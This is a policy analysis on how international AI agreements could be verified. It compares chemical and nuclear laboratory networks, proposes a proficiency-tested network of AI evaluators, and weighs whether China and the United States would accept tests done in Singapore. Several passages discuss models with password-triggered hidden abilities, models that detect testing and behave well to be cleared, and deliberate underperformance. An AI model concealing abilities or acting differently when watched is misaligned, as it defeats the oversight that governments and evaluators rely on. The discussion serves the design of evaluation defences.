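Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are generally the least developed. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect the technical methods to remain easy to evade until researchers have built and attacked them. They recommend combining several independent methods, so that a whistleblower might still expose a state that evades the chip-based checks.

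### Where Singapore's tools would fit

Most of Singapore's existing tools could do something for a verification system:

| Tool or body | Possible use | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify's process checks | Provide a starting point for standard declarations and records | Detect a false declaration |
| Project Moonshot | Run agreed tests on a submitted model | Show that the state has no other model |
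| The starter kits and the proposed ISO/IEC standard | Help testers in different countries to use the same methods | Decide how much danger is acceptable |
| The assurance sandbox | Let inspectors practise on willing companies | Prepare them for deception |
| Tester accreditation | Help to select outside specialists | Show that a specialist is independent of a government |
| The Singapore AISI | Evaluate models and improve confidential testing | Find a hidden data centre |
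| ST Engineering's planned Transparency Centre | Look for hidden functions in the inspectors' own equipment | Fully check an advanced chip |
| Singapore Customs | Record AI chips that pass through the port, if the law required it | Follow them abroad |

The Transparency Centre may be the least obvious of these. A state that lets inspectors install cameras or network devices in its data centres will worry that a rival could also use the equipment to spy on it. Specialists who can take a drone's software apart could examine this equipment too, though each side would want its own experts to repeat the work.

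The table omits AI Verify's tests of fairness, robustness and explainability because they would contribute very little to verifying a treaty. An agreement on dangerous AI would not depend on whether a loan model treats two groups equally.

### Do the skills carry over?

People who have tested chatbots have skills that an inspectorate would need, such as writing realistic tasks, checking the scores a judge model gives, and working with data that a client will not fully share. Confidentiality delayed five projects in Singapore's 2025 pilot, and a year later the Singapore AISI was testing a model whose weights it could not see.

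Testing a product and verifying a treaty may also be two ends of one scale. Ansari describes a scheme with four levels of AI auditing, the highest of which includes short-notice inspections and monitoring designed to detect active deception. A country could start with the easier levels and work up, although the scheme's designers say the highest is not yet feasible.

However, a record in assurance can make a country look ready to verify treaties when it has never done so. The name "AI Verify" makes the two easy to confuse. Diplomats in a hurry might settle for tests of submitted models because a respected laboratory already offers them, and leave the data centres unchecked. A state that was cheating would gladly accept this, since it could show a genuine Singaporean report to anyone who doubted it. Testers used to helpful clients may also accept logs that an arms inspector would suspect.

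The case that experience in testing products would transfer to verifying a treaty is convincing for evaluating models and protecting secrets, but weak for finding what a state has not declared. The American chip checks that Wong has offered to facilitate would be better practice for finding undeclared activity than anything in the assurance sandbox, because a company under suspicion may have moved its servers or replaced them with dummies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls in this way, to try out methods that an AI agreement might later need.

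Singapore could also find out how well its testers detect deception. It could pay a data centre operator to hide a forbidden training run among its ordinary work, add a few fake servers and send in a team that knew none of this. The team might miss the training run, whereas the searchers in the Deep Sabre exercises had no chance of failing.

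## How do chemical and nuclear laboratory networks work, and could AI copy them?

The OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, regularly hides chemicals in samples to see which laboratories can find them. Those that do well enough become *designated laboratories* and can analyse real samples for the OPCW. Singapore has one, and China and the United States each have at least two. The IAEA runs a similar network for nuclear samples. Most of the OPCW's laboratories belong to governments, often to their armed forces, so neither network depends on finding a neutral laboratory.

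### How a laboratory earns and loses its status

In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries for environmental samples such as soil, according to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). It keeps a separate list for biomedical samples such as blood and urine. To join the environmental list, a laboratory needs:

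- accreditation for this kind of analysis, under ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent standard
- participation in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests
- three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent tests.

The test that ended in March 2026 used seven chemicals. OPCW (2026) gave an A to 12 of the 25 regular participants for identifying all seven with enough supporting data. A Hungarian military laboratory also named all seven but received a D because its data were not good enough to support any of them. The grade is harsh but sensible, since a government accused of using nerve gas will not accept a laboratory's finding without evidence.

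Laboratories also lose marks for reporting chemicals that aren't in the samples. In the August 2025 biomedical test, which included two Novichok nerve agents, one laboratory missed all four hidden chemicals and reported two that weren't there, so it received an F (OPCW, 2025). After any error, a laboratory must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can take the next test.

Rival governments help to run these tests. For the 2026 biomedical test, a British defence laboratory agreed to prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory agreed to help evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025). Participants see a preliminary evaluation and can comment on it, so an evaluator who marked a rival unfairly would probably have to defend the mark.

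A designated laboratory normally has to take a test every year. If it does badly, the OPCW stops sending it real samples until its scores recover. Four of the 29 laboratories were suspended in March 2026, and their ratings indicate that they were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. Japan is one of the OPCW's largest funders, but its laboratory had scored two Cs and a B in its last three tests.

New laboratories can start with a simpler competency test and exchange staff with an experienced partner, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

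### Singapore's laboratory and its Chinese and American counterparts

Singapore's designated laboratory belongs to DSO National Laboratories, the country's defence research organisation. OPCW (2013) already listed it as designated. On 1 August 2016, DSO was among the first 17 laboratories to qualify to analyse biomedical samples (OPCW, *Status of the Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples*, 2016).

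DSO still holds both designations, according to the November 2025 *Statement by Ambassador Lim Hong Huai* (Lim, 2025). It has received an A in each of its last three environmental tests, including the one that ended in March 2026, and in the biomedical tests of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The biomedical column below comes from OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024).

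| Country | Environmental samples, March 2026 | Biomedical samples, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | DSO | DSO |
| China | Research Institute of Chemical Defence; Academy of Military Medical Sciences | The same two |
| United States | An army laboratory; Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | The same two, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |

The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories analyse which samples, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has used DSO. One sign of trust in Singapore's chemists is that Chua Hoe Chee of DSO, whom Tham (2018) profiles in *Agent for Chemical Defence*, became head of the OPCW's own laboratory in October 2019.

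DSO's record shows that Singapore can maintain a sensitive laboratory to an international standard for more than a decade, in a field where it has no weapons of its own. That record doesn't qualify anyone in Singapore to test AI models. The Chemical Weapons Convention helps by letting members make small amounts of banned chemicals for protective research. Singapore has no similar legal way to get the secrets it would need to test whether a model can help with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could include an exception like the Convention's, letting approved laboratories hold test material that would otherwise be too dangerous to share.

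### An investigation in Ukraine

On 28 February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka shot at an approaching drone, which crashed and burned. They reported finding two gas grenades with it. Ukraine asked the OPCW for help, and OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) describes how the investigation worked:

1. *Collection.* The next day, Ukrainian investigators collected the grenades, the drone's remains, and soil and plants from nearby. They also took soil and plants from about 15 metres away as *controls*, for comparison. Several cameras recorded them.
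2. *Handover.* An OPCW team checked that the Ukrainian seals were intact, then added its own packaging and seals. It compared the videos, documents and messages with six interviews to confirm the *chain of custody*, an unbroken record of who held each sample.
3. *Splitting.* At the OPCW's laboratory, staff divided the prepared samples into two sets while Ukrainian observers watched.
4. *Analysis.* The director-general chose two designated laboratories, which analysed the sets separately.
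5. *Report.* The results showed the tear gas CS, or chemicals related to it, in the grenades and in the soil and plants beside them. There were also very low levels of CS in the control soil. Police may use CS against rioters, but the convention bans it as a method of warfare.

Samples also get new codes before they go to laboratories. Slides by Atas, the head of Türkiye's designated laboratory, describe this step and the use of blanks, which are samples containing no relevant chemicals. A laboratory that reported tear gas in a blank would discredit its other results. Laboratories have 15 days from receiving the samples to send their final reports.

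The OPCW sometimes reports the two laboratories' findings separately, so governments can see where a conclusion depends on only one of them. In an earlier Ukrainian case, its report attributed a result for one soil sample to a single laboratory. OPCW (2025) later corrected that entry, which had listed a breakdown product of CS when the laboratory had found CS itself.

Russia objected to the findings. TASS, the Russian state news agency, emphasised that only Ukraine had collected the samples and that the director-general had picked the laboratories. Relying on Ukraine alone to collect the samples is a real weakness, because seals can show that nobody tampered with a grenade after investigators packed it, but not where it was before. The videos and witnesses help, though they also came from Ukraine. In the earlier case, OPCW (2025) could not confirm the date of one witness's photograph because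 the original file data were gone.

The complaint about the choice of laboratories is weaker, because every candidate has to pass the same tests as Russia's own two designated laboratories. A false finding would require two laboratories, working separately, to both be wrong or dishonest.

Even a correct analysis may not answer the main political question of who used the chemical. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the report on the earlier case did not identify who had used the CS.

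The OPCW can involve more laboratories if it needs to. After an attack in Syria in April 2017, two laboratories analysed samples from three people who had died, and two others analysed samples from seven hospital patients. All four found signs of sarin or a similar substance, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Director-General Shares Incontrovertible Laboratory Results Concluding Exposure to Sarin* (2017).

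### What the nuclear agency keeps for itself

IAEA inspectors collect two main kinds of sample. One is nuclear material, such as a little uranium from a fuel plant, which the agency analyses to check that the plant contains what the state declared. The agency does most of this analysis at its own laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

The other kind is usually a cotton cloth that an inspector has wiped over a surface. It may pick up particles too small to see, and these can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than the state admits. Laboratories in member states do much of the particle analysis. The agency's laboratory first screens the cloths and gives them codes so that outside analysts don't know which country they came from. It also stores spare cloths in case of a dispute.

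The agency's own experts then compare the results with what the state has declared. This step mattered in Iran, where the agency found particles of highly enriched uranium in 2003, although Iran had not declared making any. Iran said the particles came from imported second-hand equipment. The agency later examined parts from Pakistan, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. The laboratories had correctly identified the uranium, but a government that saw only their results might have wrongly concluded that Iran had made it.

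### An AI network, step by step

Suppose states agree not to release any model that can take over a hospital's computers without human help. A member submits a new model, and the others want it tested. A small central office could adapt the chemical and nuclear procedures like this:

1. *Take the sample.* The sample is the model's weights, or sealed access to them. A hash of the weights would do the job of a seal, since changing even one number would change the hash. Splitting is easier than in chemistry because every copy is identical and testing doesn't use it up. But every copy is also worth stealing, so laboratories should work through enclaves where they can, as the Singapore AISI did with a Google model.
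2. *Remove the label.* The office replaces the model's name with a code. This would hide less than it does for a soil sample, because the model may name its developer if asked and specialists may recognise its style.
3. *Test the laboratories first.* The office prepares models whose abilities it knows. One might attack a practice hospital network only after seeing a particular password, while another is a harmless blank. Researchers have already built models with password-protected abilities. A laboratory earns an A only if it finds every planted ability and records enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results. Some of these models should arrive disguised as real cases, so that a laboratory can't save its best staff for exams.
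4. *Choose the laboratories.* The office picks two or three at random from those with good recent scores for the ability in question. It leaves out laboratories from the country that submitted the model and from any country that has made an accusation about it, and keeps its choice secret.
5. *Run the tests.* The laboratories work separately. Each uses a small common set of tasks, which makes the results comparable, and a larger set of its own.
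6. *Report.* Each laboratory states what the model did, with which tools and in how many attempts. The office tells governments whether the model showed the banned ability but withholds instructions that would help an attacker. It also keeps a sealed copy for retesting, while the governments decide whether the agreement allows the model's release.

The office would need enough skilled evaluators of its own to build the practice models and notice a bad result. It would not have to pay for a whole network, because governments want such laboratories for their own use. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, describes its designated laboratory as critical to the country and uses the same expertise for incidents at home. AI safety institutes could likewise serve both the network and their own governments.

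Singapore's joint testing with other governments is the closest thing to the third step so far, but nobody had planted abilities in those models for testers to find. The participants could compare their results, but without known correct answers they couldn't tell which of them had missed something.

### How much does a second or third laboratory help?

Suppose each laboratory recognises a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 2% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one laboratory's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

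If two laboratories must agree before the office reports a danger, the chance of catching a dangerous model is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The chance of wrongly flagging a safe one is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

Suppose three laboratories decide by majority vote, and each has a 90% chance of recognising a dangerous model. The chance that all three recognise it is 72.9% (0.9³), and the chance that exactly two do is 24.3% (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority catches it 97.2% of the time. The same calculation for false alarms gives about 0.12%.

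Here is what that would mean for 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous:

| Rule | Chance of catching a dangerous model | Chance of flagging a safe model | Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | Safe models flagged, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 90% | 2% | 9 | About 20 |
| Either of two | 99% | 3.96% | 9.9 | About 39 |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.04% | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 0.12% | 9.7 | 1.2 |

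With a single laboratory, about two-thirds of the accusations would be false, and governments would soon stop believing them. Requiring two laboratories to agree would nearly eliminate false accusations but miss about two of the ten dangerous models. Such misses might be acceptable when investigating an alleged past attack, since a false accusation could worsen a war, but they are less acceptable when testing a model that millions of people are about to use.

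A majority of three is the best of these rules. The office could start with two laboratories and call in the third only when they disagree. The verdicts would be the same as if all three tested every model, but the third laboratory would test only about 41 of the 1,000 models.

### When laboratories make the same mistake

Laboratories that use the same tests will share some errors. Suppose each laboratory catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, and flaws in a common test suite cause half of each kind of mistake. All the laboratories will then miss the same 5% of dangerous models and wrongly flag the same 1% of safe ones.

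A majority of three would then catch about 94% of dangerous models instead of 97.2%. The effect on false alarms would be much worse, with the rate rising from 0.12% to about 1%. Roughly ten safe models among the 1,000 would be judged dangerous, and independent laboratories would appear to have confirmed the result. Adding more laboratories could not bring the false alarm rate below 1%.

Common methods make results easier to compare, but they also give every laboratory the same blind spots. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single international testing standard, including Singapore, which has proposed one for generative AI. Chemists combine different kinds of measurement, as Atas explains, so that a flaw in one instrument is less likely to determine the result. An AI network could similarly standardise what counts as sufficient evidence and leave much of the choice of tasks to each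 laboratory.

Models that detect when they are being tested, as some did in Singapore's joint exercise, create a similar problem. Testing a grenade doesn't change its contents, but a model that detects the test at all three laboratories may behave well enough for all three to clear it. Practice models built to underperform deliberately would show which laboratories can catch this, though a real model might be harder to catch.

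### Is AI too changeable for this system?

A molecule of the tear gas CS is the same today as it was 50 years ago, so a laboratory can measure a pure sample and check whether an unknown substance gives the same result. AI evaluators have no such reference sample for a model's ability to attack a hospital. They have only tasks that stand in for that ability, and better models can make those tasks obsolete within months.

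Chemical laboratories have not had to move at that speed. The OPCW held seven exercises and a trial test on toxins such as ricin between 2016 and 2024. A second trial, still only a step towards an official test, took about seven months, from August 2025 to March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). At the recent rate of improvement, the length of software task that AI models can handle would have nearly quadrupled in that time.

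The chemical network can adapt, however. After a 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, governments added Novichok agents to the convention's lists, and in 2025 almost every laboratory in the biomedical test identified them. An AI network would have to make changes of that size several times a year, so it would need permanent staff to write new tasks. A laboratory's A grade from the previous year would be very weak evidence of its current ability.

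The hardest difference to overcome is that a negative result is harder to interpret in AI testing. Chemists know roughly how little of a substance their instruments can detect. In the Ukrainian cases, the OPCW asked laboratories to look for relevant chemicals even at concentrations below one part per million. An AI evaluator who finds nothing has no such limit to report, because a better prompt or tool might have revealed an ability the test missed.

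Positive results in AI testing are much more like those in chemistry. If a model breaks into the practice hospital, a second laboratory can repeat the attack and governments can have their own experts check the logs. An AI network would therefore be more convincing when it found a danger than when it cleared a model. Agreements could allow for this by making clearances expire after a few months, or immediately if someone trains the model further.

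Despite these problems, proficiency tests for AI evaluators need not wait for a treaty. The chemical tests began in 1996, the year before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Tests for AI evaluators would show how often they miss abilities that someone has deliberately hidden, which governments will need to know before deciding how much to rely on the evaluators.

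## Would China and the United States accept AI tests done in Singapore?

China and the United States began official talks on AI in 2026, but they have not yet announced anything that a third country could test. An agreed limit on what models can do would create something to test. Each side would want proof that the other's models complied, but would not want the other's experts examining its own. Whether they would accept that proof from Singapore has to be inferred from their dealings with Singapore and with inspectors in other fields.

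### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The first official talks, in 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls lifted.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try AI talks again. Before the talks, Quartz (2026) reported that China now wanted technical engagement rather than political talks. But the first session, in September, was part of a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In that setting, the two sides could easily mix chips with safety again. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Washington should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety.

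The clearest result is a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, which the two governments announced after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

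Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

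The official Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to stay under human control, but the article does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

### Do they need anyone in between?

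China and the United States don't need a third country to relay alerts about AI incidents. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington would want Beijing to know within the hour that nobody had ordered an attack, and passing the message through Singapore would only slow it down. Direct lines have failed before. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recalls that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. But a third country can't make either government answer a call. Singapore might be more useful some weeks later, if Beijing doubted the American explanation and both sides wanted someone else to examine the agent's logs.

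American and Chinese experts don't need a go-between to compare test methods either. They already meet through an informal network of think tanks and universities (Ruwitch, 2026, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*).

No laboratory could check the military promise, because confirming that an officer approved a strike would require access to a command system that neither army would open to outsiders. A model that waits for approval during a test can also have that setting switched off in a war.

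Nuclear arms control gives some reason to doubt that rivals want a neutral inspector. From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. No third country took part, presumably because each government trusted its own inspectors most.

AI testing differs from missile inspection in a way that helps Singapore's case. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but an evaluator who gets a model's weights has the model. A capability score is also easier to dispute than a missile count, because it depends on which tasks the evaluators used and how hard they tried to elicit the capability.

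Singapore's best opening would therefore be an agreement to test unreleased models from both countries, but the talks are a long way from that. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the two sides to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model". Singapore could also lose this opening if enclaves become trustworthy enough for Chinese evaluators to test an American model directly without seeing its weights.

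### Singapore's ties to each side

Singapore is not a formal ally of the United States, but it has let American forces use its air and naval bases under an agreement signed in 1990. In 2019 the two governments extended the agreement to 2035. Singapore also buys American fighter aircraft and trains pilots in the United States.

In December 2025 Singapore signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. China is not a member, and much of the partnership's purpose is to reduce dependence on it. Jacob Helberg, who leads the partnership for the State Department, praised Singapore's cooperation on data centres a year later. Singapore also relies on American chips and frontier models, which tilts its position further towards the United States.

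The ties to China are mostly commercial. China has been Singapore's largest trading partner since 2013, and the two governments hold regular talks on digital policy. TikTok, which ByteDance founded, has one of its headquarters in Singapore, and Alibaba runs much of its international cloud business from there. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built early versions of Singapore's national language model, SEA-LION, on American models, but in November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen.

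China still claims authority over Chinese companies that move to Singapore. The founders of Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved the company there from China in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, Chinese officials opened a review of the sale.

China has also put pressure on Singapore more directly. In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan and kept them for two months. An American official might wonder whether a Singaporean laboratory would report a dangerous Chinese model if something similar could happen again. A Chinese official might wonder whether it would report a dangerous American model if the United States could restrict Singapore's access to chips.

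Singapore's leaders say they do not choose sides, and Prime Minister Wong has described the country as pro-Singapore rather than pro-American or pro-Chinese. They claim to judge each issue on its merits, not to stand exactly halfway between the two powers. In 2022, for example, Singapore imposed its own sanctions on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, while China refused to impose any.

The claim is reasonable for trade but less convincing for defence, because China has far less access to Singapore's bases than the United States does. Chinese military officials would probably consider this first when assessing a Singaporean laboratory.

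### Why China might refuse

China would probably worry most about who else could read the results. Singapore belongs to a network for AI measurement that includes the United States and Britain but not China, and it has offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. Even if Singapore sincerely promised to keep a Chinese model's results secret, China would have no good way to check that it did.

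This fear has a precedent. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. The UN ran those inspections, so putting the laboratory under an international body would not fully reassure China either.

An accurate test could also hurt China. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless. In November Bessent said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If Singapore found that a new Qwen model could break into hospital computer systems, American officials could cite the finding to justify more sanctions, even if an American model had done just as badly.

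Coverage of the talks often mentions Chinese suspicion of American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was pulling ahead. People who believe that will tend to see a demand for testing as a way to slow China down.

China is also building its own institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as the headquarters. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, it announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. Its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A government that wants Shanghai to be a centre of AI governance has little reason to help Singapore become one, especially as China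 and the United States now compete for AI partners in Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026).

### Why China might agree

If China and the United States opened their models to the same tests, China might learn more than it gave away. American evaluators can already test the many Chinese models that anyone can download, while the leading American models are mostly closed. This advantage could shrink if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models for download.

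China would probably also want to help design the tests, and it has accepted that kind of arrangement elsewhere. A Chinese military laboratory helps evaluate the OPCW's proficiency tests, and Chinese researchers helped plan the Singapore meetings on AI safety.

China has also let in foreign inspectors. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force. OPCW inspectors visit its chemical plants and the places where Japan abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. But China chooses which civilian nuclear sites to offer the IAEA, and the agency's inspections do not cover its nuclear weapons. An AI agreement on the same pattern would cover commercial models but not military ones.

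Official language is at least friendly to cooperation. In The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), the Chinese government welcomes the new dialogue. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from a security research centre at Tsinghua, argues that the two countries should work together on governing AI. Such statements are easy to make. More usefully, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the same centre, told Lim and Kok that the alert system rests on shared vulnerabilities and does not require strategic trust first. The same could be true of a narrow test, such as one for whether a model helps criminals attack hospitals.

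### Why the United States might refuse

American developers have more secrets to lose, and the US government already restricts who can use their models. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. A government that worries about foreigners using a model is unlikely to want the model's weights sent abroad for testing.

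The US Commerce Department's classification of Singapore as a higher risk for chip diversion makes it harder for the United States to accept tests done there. But the classification is not a very good guide to whether a Singaporean laboratory could keep a secret, because one guarded building is easier to secure than a whole port. Singapore's defence scientists have also long handled sensitive chemical samples. Model weights carry a different risk, since a thief could copy them within hours and nobody could get them back.

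American law on chemical weapons is an even worse sign. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 on the condition that no sample collected in the United States be sent to a laboratory abroad. A law passed the following year also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If the Senate would not let chemical samples leave the country, it would probably object to sending Singapore the weights of OpenAI's newest model.

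Washington may also see little to gain from foreign testing of its models. It already reviews models before release, in a process that the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) calls only nominally "voluntary". It may not want to accept limits that would need checking, either. At the September summit, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because they might weaken the American lead, and the White House has warned against dialogue that drifts towards global governance.

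### Why the United States might agree

The best reason for the United States to accept tests done in Singapore would be to learn about Chinese models that nobody can download. If Bessent is right that Chinese models are dangerous, Washington should want someone to test the next one before its release. China would be far more likely to show it to Singapore than to an American agency.

American officials would trust a Singaporean report on a Chinese model more than one from almost any other country that China might accept, because Singapore is aligned with the United States. They already share military facilities and export-control cases with Singapore, and Helberg wants it to set a standard for trusted data centres.

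Singapore could also test models without hosting them, which might get around the Senate's objection. Its evaluators could work remotely, as in the Singapore AISI's pilot with Google, while an American model stayed in Virginia and a Chinese one in Guizhou. Trust in the hardware would still be the weak point.

Many of the qualities that make Singapore acceptable to the United States also make China suspicious of it. Dividing the work differently might solve this problem, but more statements of neutrality would not.

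### Three possible arrangements

Singapore could test alone, share the work with one Chinese and one American laboratory, or host an international staff. The reactions in the table are inferences from the record, not positions either government has taken.

| Arrangement | Likely Chinese reaction | Likely American reaction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Singapore AISI tests alone | Tolerates tests of released models, refuses for secret ones | Welcomes tests of Chinese models, resists tests of its own | One leak or mistake could discredit the whole system |
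| Singapore works with one Chinese and one American laboratory | Most likely to accept, because it helps to design and run the tests | Might accept if American models stay in American data centres | The two rivals may disagree every time |
| An international staff works from Singapore | Might accept with enough senior posts, but would prefer Shanghai | Least likely to accept, because it means a new global body | Would take years to build |

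The second arrangement looks fairest, but a simple vote would undermine it. If the American laboratory always passed American models and failed Chinese ones, and the Chinese laboratory did the opposite, their votes would cancel out and Singapore would decide every case.

That would also waste the benefit of having three laboratories. In the earlier example, where each laboratory catches 90% of dangerous models, two partisan votes would mean that the majority catches 90% instead of 97%, no more than Singapore would alone. Excluding the laboratories of the country that submitted the model and the country that accused it would not help, because with only these three members, Singapore's laboratory would again be the only one left.

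A better rule would rely on evidence instead of votes. Any laboratory that reported a danger would have to share its full logs, and the other two would try to repeat the result. If a model had broken into a practice hospital network, a Chinese or American laboratory would find it awkward to deny that in front of the others. The rule would work less well for clearing models as safe, since a partisan laboratory could keep asking for more tests. The agreement could set the number of tests in advance, or add laboratories from countries such as Brazil and Switzerland.

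An international staff would do more to separate the findings from Singapore's government. Chinese and American specialists could work in the same office, and each country could refuse particular inspectors, as states can under IAEA safeguards. But the Trump administration ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations in January 2026, so it is unlikely to pay for another one soon. Some of the staff might also report to their home countries' intelligence services.

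The shared arrangement is therefore the most plausible one to try first, and it could begin without anyone sharing secrets. The three laboratories could test models that anyone can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, after an outsider planted a few hidden abilities in copies of each. If the Chinese laboratory found the planted abilities only in Gemma and the American one found them only in Qwen, both governments would know not to rely on those laboratories for more serious tests.
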